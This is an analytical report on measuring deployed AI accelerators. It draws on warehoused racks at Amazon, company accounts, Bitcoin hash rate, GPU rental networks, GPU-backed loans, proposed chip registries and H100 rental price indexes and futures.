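Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. With 3.3-fold annual growth, 54% of all delivered chips would be running. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give only 30%, and applying the average delay of eight months would give 45%. A few very slow sites are therefore weak evidence of how many chips are running overall.

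### Chips without power at Microsoft and Amazon

In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips it could not plug in. TechRadar presents the remark as a plain statement that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him at greater length. He was answering a question about a possible surplus of computing capacity, and first said that a company "may" end up with such chips if it can't build fast enough near power. He then called this "my problem today" and blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. The remark is good evidence that some chips were waiting, but Nadella did not say how many.

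TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* describes a 2026 case, citing internal emails first reported by Business Insider about a process called Early Rack Receipt. Amazon's cloud business expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Some sites had room for the racks but not enough power, so the racks went to intermediate warehouses.

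At $50,000 per accelerator, including the rest of the rack, $5 billion would buy about 100,000 GB300s. They would need around 220 megawatts of IT power. The emails give expected deliveries, though, and the amount in storage also depends on how long each rack stays:

value in storage = monthly arrivals × average months in storage

With $3 billion of racks arriving each month, a two-month stay would leave $6 billion of them in the warehouses, and a six-month stay $18 billion. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) cites an email saying that at least one team lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centres. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson denied this was true of the company as a whole and called storing finished hardware near its sites common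 practice. Both accounts can be right, since a company may routinely store racks for a few weeks and still have no installation date for some of them.

### What buyers' accounts add

A buyer's accounts can help to show how much hardware is waiting, because different entries change at different stages.

| Entry in the accounts | When it normally changes | What a growing stock of idle chips would do |
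|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | When the company acquires or pays for equipment | Nothing distinctive |
| Construction in progress, or assets not yet in service | Between purchase and first use | Raise the balance |
| Depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing | From first use | Make it lag behind spending |
| Leases signed but not begun | From signature until the site is available | Nothing directly, but late sites would keep the total high |

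Suppose a company buys $24 billion of servers in one quarter and spreads their cost over six years, or 24 quarters. Once all the servers are in use, quarterly depreciation rises by $1 billion. If half stay in a warehouse, it rises by $0.5 billion, and $12 billion remains in assets not yet in service.

SpaceX's depreciation on GPUs rose by about $1.7 billion in 2025, but some of that increase came from chips that began operating in September 2024 and had their first full year of use in 2025. An analyst who attributed the whole increase to new hardware would overestimate how much SpaceX installed that year.

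Construction in progress also mixes servers with buildings. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) puts the total in buyers' accounts at more than $374 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, that would cover 31 gigawatts of data centres with no chips in them. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, cites an estimate that Amazon alone has 44 gigawatts in development. A high total is therefore only weak evidence of stored chips unless the company reports servers separately.

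Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $18.2 billion in the year to June 2025 to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026. Hyperscalers' total capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for the year.

Amazon used to pay for racks after installation, so its capital spending was fairly good evidence of deployment. Under Early Rack Receipt, it pays earlier because other buyers might otherwise take the racks. The switch moves some spending forward without adding any chips, which could make growth look faster for a few quarters. Amazon was also reportedly looking to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. That would reduce the equipment it owns, even though the same chips would keep running in the same halls.

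Signed contracts overstate the computing capacity in use even more than chip deliveries do. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy $14.2 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave by the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of its $2 billion revenue. Meta was therefore spending at a rate of at most $800 million a year. Counting the contract as working capacity from the day of signing would have overstated the capacity Meta was using by a factor of about three or more.

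### Comparing chip sales with new data centres

In principle, if chips are being stored, the chips sold in a year should need more power than the data-centre capacity opened that year can supply. The calculation below illustrates this method and its weaknesses. It uses Nvidia's revenue for the year to October 2026 and assumes that every chip is a GB300.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
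| Nvidia's total revenue | Four quarters | $362 billion |
| Revenue from accelerators | × 93% from data centres × 83% for compute | $279 billion |
| Accelerators | ÷ $43,000 | 6.5 million |
| IT power | × 2.2 kW | 14 GW |
| Other designers' chips included | ÷ 65%, Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 | 22 GW |
| Total site power | × 1.3 for cooling and losses | 29 GW |
| Located in the United States | × 78% | 22 GW |

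The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to open in the United States in 2026. On the face of it, 10 gigawatts' worth of chips had nowhere to go. But several other things could account for the difference:

- **Timing.** With a one-quarter delay, the chips that started work in the year to October are those sold in the year to July. This lowers the requirement by 16%.
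- **Price.** An average price of $50,000 instead of $43,000 would lower it by 14%.
- **Definition of power.** If Sightline's 12 gigawatts is IT power, the requirement should leave out cooling and losses.
- **Existing space.** Some chips replace older servers or go into halls that opened earlier.
- **Missing sites.** A list of announced projects can omit small sites and extensions.
- **Storage.** Some chips are in warehouses or in transit.

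The changes to timing, price and the definition of power would together reduce the requirement to about 12.5 gigawatts, which would close the gap without an unusual number of chips in storage. The gap could also be much larger. In April, only about a third of the 12 gigawatts was under active construction, and a site that takes 12–18 months to build could not have opened in 2026 if work had not begun. Unless that third excludes sites already finished, only about 4 gigawatts would have opened. To be useful, this test needs the total capacity of data centres that actually opened, measured with the same definition of power as the chip estimate.

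### Are warehouses full of unused chips?

Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that most of the GPUs are now in storage and that Nvidia's growth depends on speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. He estimates that warehouses hold more than $200 billion of GPUs.

Zitron's figure was roughly equal to Nvidia's total revenue for the six months before his article appeared on 22 September. An average delay of about two quarters between sale and operation, the top of Epoch AI's range, would leave that much hardware not yet running. A one-quarter delay would leave about $110 billion of Nvidia's products not yet running, much of it in server factories, in transit or being installed. Zitron's figure could therefore be right as a total for all undeployed hardware, but the normal delay could account for more than half of it.

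The evidence that chips typically take years to install is much weaker. If total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, most of it would be idle only if the typical delay exceeded seven months. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, only around the end of 2024, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s running by October 2025. Those chips cannot have waited much more than nine months, and probably waited far less.

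Zitron also relies on figures for Microsoft. An investigation with the Guardian found that the company had about 2.2 million GPUs, which Zitron estimates at about 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg similarly reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts centred on AI chips. But Zitron describes the GPUs as mostly H100s and H200s, and 2.2 million of those would need 3.2 gigawatts, using Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts of IT power each. Zitron's 2 gigawatts may count only the power of the chips themselves, or the total may include many older, smaller GPUs. The other 10 gigawatts are not evidence of missing chips, since Microsoft also runs a large cloud business on ordinary servers.

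Epoch AI argues that persistent delays would eventually reduce chip sales, because buyers would stop paying for hardware they could not install. Nvidia's continued growth therefore suggests that there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. This inference is reasonable over several years but weaker over a few quarters, when buyers may stockpile chips to secure supply. Credit and longer payment terms from Nvidia could help them stockpile for longer.

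Demand looked strong for most of 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rental prices were high in October, but this can't settle the dispute, because chips sitting in warehouses would also help keep prices up by limiting the supply for rent.

More recent evidence points to a different problem, a lack of buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November. More electricity would let Amazon use the racks it has in storage, but would not by itself create demand for unsold servers.

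A steep rise in servers not yet in service, together with depreciation that lagged behind spending by more than normal installation time could explain, would be better evidence of large-scale hoarding. Records of how long racks stay in storage would be even better. Amazon must have these records, but the published accounts of its emails include only expected arrivals.

### Retirement and failure

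For now, retired chips make little difference to estimates of total computing capacity. At 3.3-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old account for less than 3% of the capacity ever sold.

At a single site, replacement can matter a great deal. Suppose an owner clears 100 megawatts of H100s and installs GB200s, which use about 2,090 watts of IT power each and provide 2.53 H100e:

100 MW of H100s = 69,000 chips = 69,000 H100e

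100 MW of GB200s = 48,000 chips = 121,000 H100e

The number of chips falls by 30% while computing capacity rises by 76%. An estimate that added the new chips without removing the old ones would give 190,000 H100e, more than 50% above the true figure. Scarce power makes such replacements attractive, although high rents for old chips give owners a reason to keep them running. The old chips may also move to another site. Linda Li, of the recycling firm Re-Teck, argues that owners should plan for the second life of AI hardware before they install it (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

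Failures are harder to count because operators repair or replace parts without any public record. Faults elsewhere in the building can also shut down chips that work. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reports damage from the sharp swings in power use that AI workloads cause.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

A working data centre may serve a company that owns none of its hardware. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100 equivalents, previously served SpaceX's AI developer, SpaceXAI. The buildings, cooling and grid connection stayed the same, so permits and satellite images would not have revealed the change.

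Epoch AI estimates the capacity available to five leading developers from a mixture of disclosures, leaks and informed guesses:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | A share of Google's chips |
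| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | A share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Known chips at Colossus |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running. OpenAI's figure is among the better supported, because a separate estimate based on its spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends on a competitor's view of its capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud services, but the memo implies it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

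The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies use accelerators for many other purposes. Google said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes both outside customers and companies that use DeepMind's models. Meta runs large models that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates that 33–80% of Meta's capacity is left for its AI lab. Even an exact count of Meta's working chips would leave the lab's capacity uncertain by more than a factor of two.

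## What blockchain records show about AI hardware

Most evidence about working accelerators arrives late or comes from the companies that own them. Blockchains seem to offer better evidence. Anyone can read a new entry within minutes, and nobody can quietly alter an old one because many computers keep copies. Every entry also carries a digital signature showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved it.

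These guarantees cover only the entry itself. If a company records that it has 1,000 H100s in Texas, the signature proves that someone with the company's key wrote the entry, but not that the chips exist, have shipped or are running. That information has to come from someone outside the blockchain, a difficulty programmers call the oracle problem. Payments in a blockchain's own currency are an exception, because the ledger determines who owns the money. Some blockchains also host bets and futures on AI, but these produce prices, not records of hardware.

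### Inferring machines and power from Bitcoin

Bitcoin shows that a blockchain can sometimes reveal physical machines. Its miners compete to add the next block of transactions by making huge numbers of guesses, called hashes, until one produces a result below a target. The network's difficulty measures how rare such results are. On average, finding a block takes difficulty × 2³² guesses, and the software aims for one block every 600 seconds, so:

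hash rate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ 600

Miners can't keep producing valid Bitcoin blocks at the target pace without making roughly as many guesses as the difficulty implies. The difficulty is therefore evidence that machines are running, whatever their owners disclose. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, which implies 1,039 exahashes per second (EH/s), or about a thousand billion billion guesses per second.

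Bitcoin's software resets the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, based on how long those blocks took. This keeps the ratio of hash rate to difficulty almost constant (Cook, *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, 2026). Because block times vary by chance, an estimate of hash rate from two weeks of blocks is uncertain by about 2%, and one from a single day's blocks by about 8%. On 26 November the network went 98 minutes without a block, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Chance alone would produce about three gaps that long each year, so this one isn't evidence that miners had switched off machines.

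Estimating power takes one more step:

power = hash rate × energy per hash × PUE

Energy per hash depends on the mining machines, which the blockchain doesn't record. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index bounds it by assuming that electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and that miners run only machines that earn more than their electricity costs. The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.01. The upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that is still profitable, with a PUE of 1.20.

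On 23 November 2026, a thousand terahashes per second of mining capacity earned $29.36 a day. A machine that uses 24.5 joules per terahash (J/TH) would spend about that much on electricity, so 24.5 J/TH was the break-even point. If the best machines use 10 J/TH, roughly what manufacturers had planned for 2025, the range is:

lower bound: 1,039 EH/s × 10 J/TH × 1.01 = 10.5 gigawatts

upper bound: 1,039 EH/s × 24.5 J/TH × 1.20 = 30.5 gigawatts

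The upper figure is almost three times the lower, although both use the same hash rate. Surveys can narrow the range. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) covered 49 companies with nearly half of Bitcoin's hash rate and found an average of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024. At the hash rate of the time, that meant 138 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the index's estimate of 137.4.

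The close match is partly luck, because the index is based on more efficient machines, at 25.3 J/TH, but includes an extra 10% for cooling and losses that the survey calculation left out. Adding the same 10% to the survey figure would give about 152 terawatt-hours, 11% more than the index, which is still good agreement for an industry with no register of its equipment. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate for December 2025 of 190 terawatt-hours a year. This is an average of 21.7 gigawatts, near the middle of the range calculated above.

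Growth in the hash rate is a poor measure of growth in electricity use. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, the hash rate rose by 455%, but electricity use rose by only 111% because miners bought more efficient machines.

### Why AI work leaves no such trace

The Bitcoin method depends on a public contest whose winning answers anyone can check immediately. AI developers have no such contest, so a company can train a model on 100,000 accelerators without publishing anything, and no public measure like Bitcoin's mining difficulty rises when it adds more. A cryptographic proof can show that a computer carried out a particular calculation, but the computer's owner would have to choose to produce and publish it.

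Bitcoin's hash rate can't serve as a substitute either, because its miners use chips that only compute hashes. Miners on Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, used GPUs until 2022, so its hash rate was a rough guide to how many graphics cards were mining. Ethereum then replaced mining with a system in which participants lock up money as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts its electricity use at 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, about 1/24,000 of Bitcoin's. The blockchains that GPU rental projects use work in a similar way, so their own operation reveals almost nothing about accelerators.

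### Networks that rent out GPUs

Several projects let owners of spare GPUs rent them to strangers and keep some of the rental records on a blockchain. On Akash, a customer posts an order, providers bid for it, and the accepted bid becomes a lease. The orders, bids, leases and payments are on-chain. Akash's console collects the number of GPUs each provider has from the provider's own software.

Published figures for Akash differ widely. Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and 60% average use in 2025. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, summarising a report by the research firm Messari, gives an average of 334 GPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with 84 in use. A snapshot from 23 June in indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* lists 249 GPUs, with 119 in use. Messari counted 58 active providers and indiebuidl 61, while DEXTools' *What Is Akash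 Network?* claims 200 to 300. The lower counts are more convincing because two separate sources nearly agree, while the higher figure is a round range from a promotional guide.

Payments can be used to check how many GPUs are in use without relying on providers' reports. Akash customers spent $253,250 on leases in the first quarter, enough to rent about 117 GPUs for the whole quarter at $1 per GPU-hour. A figure of 84 in use is therefore plausible, but several thousand is not. The check is imperfect because some of the money paid for ordinary processors, and a provider could rent its own machines to look busy. The number of leases is a much less useful measure, since new leases rose by 27% from the previous quarter while lease revenue fell by 45%.

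The newsletter Own Your Mind gives io.net's network 327,000 "verified" GPUs in more than 138 countries, but notes that io.net's own servers verify the GPUs and assign the work. Solana Compass' *io.net* reports that the newsletter also compared payments in June 2026 and found that customer purchases recorded on-chain came to roughly 3% of what suppliers received. Some customers may have paid in ways that the blockchain doesn't record, so 3% could understate demand. Still, suppliers' earnings are a bad measure of how much work their GPUs do, because io.net also pays suppliers in tokens that it set aside as rewards.

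Akash's 334 GPUs would be about 0.002% of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025. Io.net's 327,000 would be 1.6% if they were all data-centre chips, but these networks also accept consumer graphics cards. Io.net reports that only tens of thousands of its GPUs are ready to work together in clusters, which would be at most 0.5% of the accelerators shipped.

Chip counts are even harder to estimate for two other well-known networks, Aethir and Render. Aethir advertises its size in "containers", which are software units that need not correspond to one accelerator each. Render began as a market for 3D graphics and prices work using a graphics benchmark. Token payments on either network show that money moved, but an analyst would need private records to learn which chips did the work.

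### The fake GPUs of April 2024

Rewarding people for supplying GPUs also gives them a reason to fake them. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes how people faked hardware to claim a larger share of the free tokens that io.net was about to distribute to suppliers in April 2024. Some used virtual GPUs, which are software imitations. Others exploited a leak of user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on io.net's public explorer.

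Io.net's founder, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The company added firewalls and security patches, and suppliers had to restart and update their software to rejoin. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* reports that active connections then fell from 600,000 to 10,000. Neither figure was a reliable count of GPUs, because the 600,000 probably included many fakes and the 10,000 left out real machines that had not yet restarted.

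Io.net now tests its suppliers' devices with computing puzzles, as its documentation describes in *Proof of Work*. A device that solves a puzzle quickly enough must have real computing power, so imitating devices in software is much less profitable. But the test can't show how many chips there are unless every device has to answer at the same moment. Otherwise, one fast GPU could answer for several accounts in turn. Outsiders also have to trust io.net's servers to set the puzzles and report the results honestly.

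### Loans and tokens backed by GPUs

A lender has more to lose from a missing GPU than a rental network does, so records of loans might be more reliable. USD.AI lends digital dollars to owners of GPUs and takes tokens that represent the hardware as security. Its documentation, *CALIBER [Yield]*, sets out how it links a token to a machine:

1. The borrower transfers the GPUs to a separate company, which keeps them out of reach of its other creditors.
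2. That company signs an agreement with the data centre, which confirms that it holds the GPUs on the company's behalf.
3. Permian Labs, the firm that developed USD.AI, creates a token that serves as a legal document of title.
4. The borrower deposits the token in a program on the blockchain and receives the loan.

Each token represents specific hardware rather than a share in a pool. If the borrower stops paying, the program can auction the token, and the buyer gains the right to collect the hardware.

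The evidence that the GPUs exist is therefore a set of ordinary documents. According to *How USD.AI GPU Loans Work* (2025), a curator first checks which GPUs the borrower owns and what they are worth. The data centre must be insurable and able to issue a warehouse receipt, and the insurance must cover the full replacement cost. Neither account mentions serial numbers or regular inspections after the loan begins. Without them, someone reading the blockchain could not tell whether the GPUs in the building were still the ones listed in the paperwork.

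The parties who vouch for the hardware have mixed incentives. The curator invests in the part of each loan that takes losses first, so it has good reason to check carefully. The data centre earns fees from housing the borrower's equipment, and Permian Labs, the only firm approved to create the tokens, benefits when USD.AI lends more. USD.AI concedes in *Legal Framework* that "smart contracts alone can't enforce a lien on a rack of H100s". In *GWRTs*, it claims to be the first to treat data centres as warehouses under US commercial law, so courts have had little chance to test the arrangement.

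The sums are also small. USD.AI had $265 million in loan reserves on 28 August 2026, according to The Defiant's *Bullish Provides USD.AI $100 Million Facility for GPU-Backed Loans*. Even if it had lent only half of the hardware's value, the collateral would be about 12,000 accelerators at $45,000 each. By comparison, *How to Price a GPU Loan* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) forecasts more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029.

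Changes in the loan total don't track changes in hardware either. Borrowers repay the principal over three years, so after 18 months the balance on a loan has halved, while the same GPUs may still be running. A new loan may also refinance old chips. The token normally appears after delivery, and often after installation, because the data centre has to confirm that it holds the GPUs. However, USD.AI offers to put money in escrow when a borrower makes a down payment on an order, and to release it at installation. If these payments were visible on-chain and identified the hardware, they could show planned deployments weeks or months ahead, though still for only a tiny part of the market.

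### A registry of chips

A registry could in principle cover the whole market. The chip designer would give every accelerator a secret key that its owner cannot copy, and publish a matching public key. The factory, the distributor and the buyer would each sign a record when the chip changed hands. After installation, the chip could sign a random message to show that it was switched on, and the time it took to reply would limit how far away it could be.

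No public registry of this kind existed in late 2026, so Epoch AI and others still estimate chip numbers from revenue and cooling equipment. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed that exported accelerators be able to verify their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but it would not by itself give the public a count.

Recording a transfer should cost very little compared with an accelerator that sells for around $40,000. Inspections are more expensive, though random sampling reduces the number needed. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one gone:

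1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Secrecy is a harder problem, because Nvidia's largest customers compete with one another and with Nvidia. A registry could publish a digital fingerprint of each record instead of the record itself. But serial numbers tend to follow a pattern, so a rival could compute the fingerprint of every likely number and look for matches. Adding a random secret to each record would prevent this. Anyone could still count the entries unless each one covered a batch of unknown size, but hiding batch sizes would make the registry of little use to forecasters.

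The records could also be false. An owner could sell chips abroad and continue to list them, or sell the company that owns them without recording any transfer of the hardware. A blockchain would stop the owner from rewriting old records, but only a reply from the chip or an inspection, such as Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites, could reveal a new false record. A regulator could keep the same records in an ordinary database, so the case for a blockchain is strongest where governments or companies don't trust one another to run that database.

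### Does any on-chain series lead deployment?

No on-chain data series is currently a leading indicator of AI hardware deployment. The rental networks record GPUs that already exist, and both these networks and the GPU-backed loans cover too little of the market.

The closest thing to a sign of AI hardware in blockchain records is a fall in Bitcoin's hash rate, since miners have land and grid connections that AI companies want. A miner that clears a site for accelerators switches off its old machines first, and the drop would show up within weeks. By late November 2026, the hash rate was about 8%, or 90 EH/s, lower than a year earlier, its first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021. At 24.5 J/TH, the missing machines would have used 2.2 gigawatts, enough for about 1.1 million accelerators at 2,000 watts of site power each.

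But most of that power may have nothing to do with AI. Bitcoin's price fell by 26% between 29 October and 27 November, and 品傳媒 reports that the analytics firm Glassnode blames the price and low mining income for the annual decline. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* attributes the retreat of listed mining companies to weak mining economics and to competition from AI for power and capital. A machine switched off to save money looks the same on the blockchain as one removed to make room for GPUs, and new mines elsewhere can hide a conversion completely.

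In the preliminary Cambridge survey, only about 10% of miners had allocated any power to AI or similar computing. More than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it, but Alexander Neumueller, who presented the results, warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy". Converting a site takes new cooling, better networking and a lot of money, so the delay between the end of mining and the first AI workload could vary greatly. A miner's lease announcement or building permit is a better early sign, because it names the site and usually the purpose.

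## Rental rates, futures and share prices as signals

The GPU rental networks on blockchains are tiny, but the ordinary rental market is large. CoreWeave alone earned $2 billion from it in the first quarter of 2026. Some rental prices are published daily, far sooner than customs data or company accounts, and they reflect information outsiders can't see, such as how full a provider's data centres are. But estimating the amount of working hardware from these prices requires several assumptions.

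### How rental indexes are built

A rental index is a published average of the hourly price of renting a given accelerator. Its level depends heavily on which rentals it covers. Spot and on-demand rentals start immediately with little or no commitment, but most of the market consists of privately negotiated contracts for six months or longer.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduces an index for one-year H100 contracts. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 market participants, including neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out accelerators). It takes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. This gives it prices that nobody posts online, but outsiders can't check the survey answers.

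Silicon Data, a pricing company, publishes daily benchmarks. It collects prices from neoclouds, hyperscalers, data-centre operators and private rentals, then adjusts them to a standard hourly rate (杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*). Its rival Ornn tracks live spot prices (noblefx, *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure*). Compute Desk uses private transactions and offers from cloud providers, and adjusts them for location and equipment (Transformer, *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*).

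| Index | Prices it uses | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis H100 | Monthly survey, checked against deals | One-year contracts |
| Silicon Data H100 and B200, futures version | Hourly neocloud prices | On demand |
| Ornn | Live market prices | Spot |
| Compute Desk | Private transactions and offers | Adjusted to a standard rental |

On-demand prices can be slow to change. Providers usually fix a price and let the share of GPUs in use vary, according to SemiAnalysis. If a provider charges $2.50 an hour and the share of its GPUs in use rises from 70% to 100%, demand has grown by more than 40% with no change in price. The provider may then raise the price to $3.00 in one step. An index of posted prices would show a sudden jump weeks after the market had tightened.

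The indexes also treat every H100 as the same product. Silicon Data's own research found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by up to 38% in real use.

### Different prices for the same chip

Published H100 prices differ widely even within the same month. The September figures below come from *AquiLLM* (2026), which evaluates a research assistant and checks what it would cost to run. The two market-implied rates come from *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026), which derives them from bets on Ornn's index at Kalshi, an exchange for wagers on future events.

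| Month in 2026 | Price | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| March | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | 2.35 |
| March | Implied by bets on Ornn's index | about 1.70 |
| August | Implied by bets on Ornn's index | about 2.75 |
| September | RunPod, on demand | 1.99–3.49 |
| September | Amazon, on demand, in groups of eight | 6.88 |
| September | Microsoft, on demand | 6.98 |

Including hyperscalers' prices in an index can change it more than a year of market movements does. The equal-weighted average of Microsoft's price and the middle of RunPod's range would be $4.86. Without Microsoft, it would be $2.74. Hyperscalers' largest customers also negotiate discounts, so few of them may pay the posted rate.

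In March the one-year rate was 38% above the rate implied by the bets. This is surprising, because customers normally get a discount for a long commitment. Some providers may have been slow to raise their spot prices, or customers may have paid extra for a guaranteed supply when on-demand GPUs had sold out. The bets might also have been unreliable, since few people were trading.

The choice of price greatly affects estimates of what the world's accelerators are worth. The US futures regulator's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (CFTC, 2026) quotes an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the computing capacity installed at the end of 2025 provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. That is $2.45 to $7.42 per H100e-hour, counting every hour of the year and the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then. The range is about as wide as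 the gap between the price of a one-year contract and a hyperscaler's posted price.

### The H100 rate since October 2025

The SemiAnalysis one-year rental rate for H100s rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

Even the March figure may have been out of date within weeks. SemiAnalysis reported that the rate passed $2 in late January and rose another 15–20% by mid-to-late February, which gives roughly $2.30–2.40. It expected a similar increase by the end of March, to about $2.65–2.90.

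Later evidence comes from other price series. The rate implied by Kalshi bets rose by more than half between March and mid-August, to about $2.75. Armani puts the increase for the newer B200 and H200 chips at nearly 80%. Ornn's B200 index fell by 13% between 20 July and 17 August, to $6.17. In late November, The Information reported falling rental rates and unsold servers, so the shortage seems to have eased by the end of the year. These series shouldn't be joined into one line, because a switch from one-year contracts to spot prices would look like a change in the market.

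### More demand or less supply?

A simple example shows why a higher rent doesn't reveal how much hardware is running. Suppose a market has 100,000 GPUs for rent at $2 an hour. The number that customers want to rent, in thousands, is:

GPUs wanted = D − 25 × hourly price

D stands for the strength of demand and is 150 today. Providers can't build a data centre in a few weeks, so the number of GPUs is fixed in the short run and the price adjusts until customers want exactly that many:

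hourly price = (D − GPUs available) ÷ 25

Providers expect D to reach 170 in six months and plan to add 20,000 GPUs, which would keep the price at $2. Here is what happens if either expectation is wrong:

| Six months later | D | GPUs running | Hourly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 170 | 120,000 | $2.00 |
| Demand grows faster | 190 | 120,000 | $2.80 |
| The new GPUs are late | 170 | 100,000 | $2.80 |
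| Twice as many new GPUs open | 170 | 140,000 | $1.20 |

The price rises by 40% both when demand is strong and when the new GPUs are late, but there are 20% more GPUs running in the first case. Deployment grows most in the last row, where the price falls, so an analyst who treated rising prices as a sign of rapid deployment would wrongly infer that it was slower there than in the cases where the price rises.

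Both causes were present in early 2026. AI agents and video generation increased demand, while a sharp rise in memory prices led server makers to raise prices by more than their costs had risen. SemiAnalysis says some operators delayed or abandoned deployments as a result. AI developers also renewed their existing H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market without changing the number in use.

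High rents can still be an early sign of deployment, because they encourage providers to order more chips. In March, new Blackwell systems had a wait that lasted into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. Any hardware ordered in response to the rise in rents therefore couldn't start work until several months later. The amount of hardware depended on supplies of chips and power, which the rental rate doesn't measure.

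### Did the CME futures open?

A futures contract fixes a price today for something to be bought or sold later. In August, CME Group, which runs several of the largest futures exchanges, announced that it would launch futures on H100 and B200 rental rates on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review (CME Group, 2026).

CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes futures contracts that each cover 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. Monthly contracts would extend 36 months ahead. They settle in cash against Silicon Data's index of on-demand neocloud prices, so no one delivers computing capacity.

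Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s and fears lower rents. It could sell 1,000 contracts at $2.75 an hour. If the index fell to $2.25, it would gain:

$0.50 × 730 × 1,000 = $365,000

This would make up for the lower rent, provided its own prices had fallen as much as the index. The prices of a neocloud that mainly signs one-year contracts might not have fallen that much.

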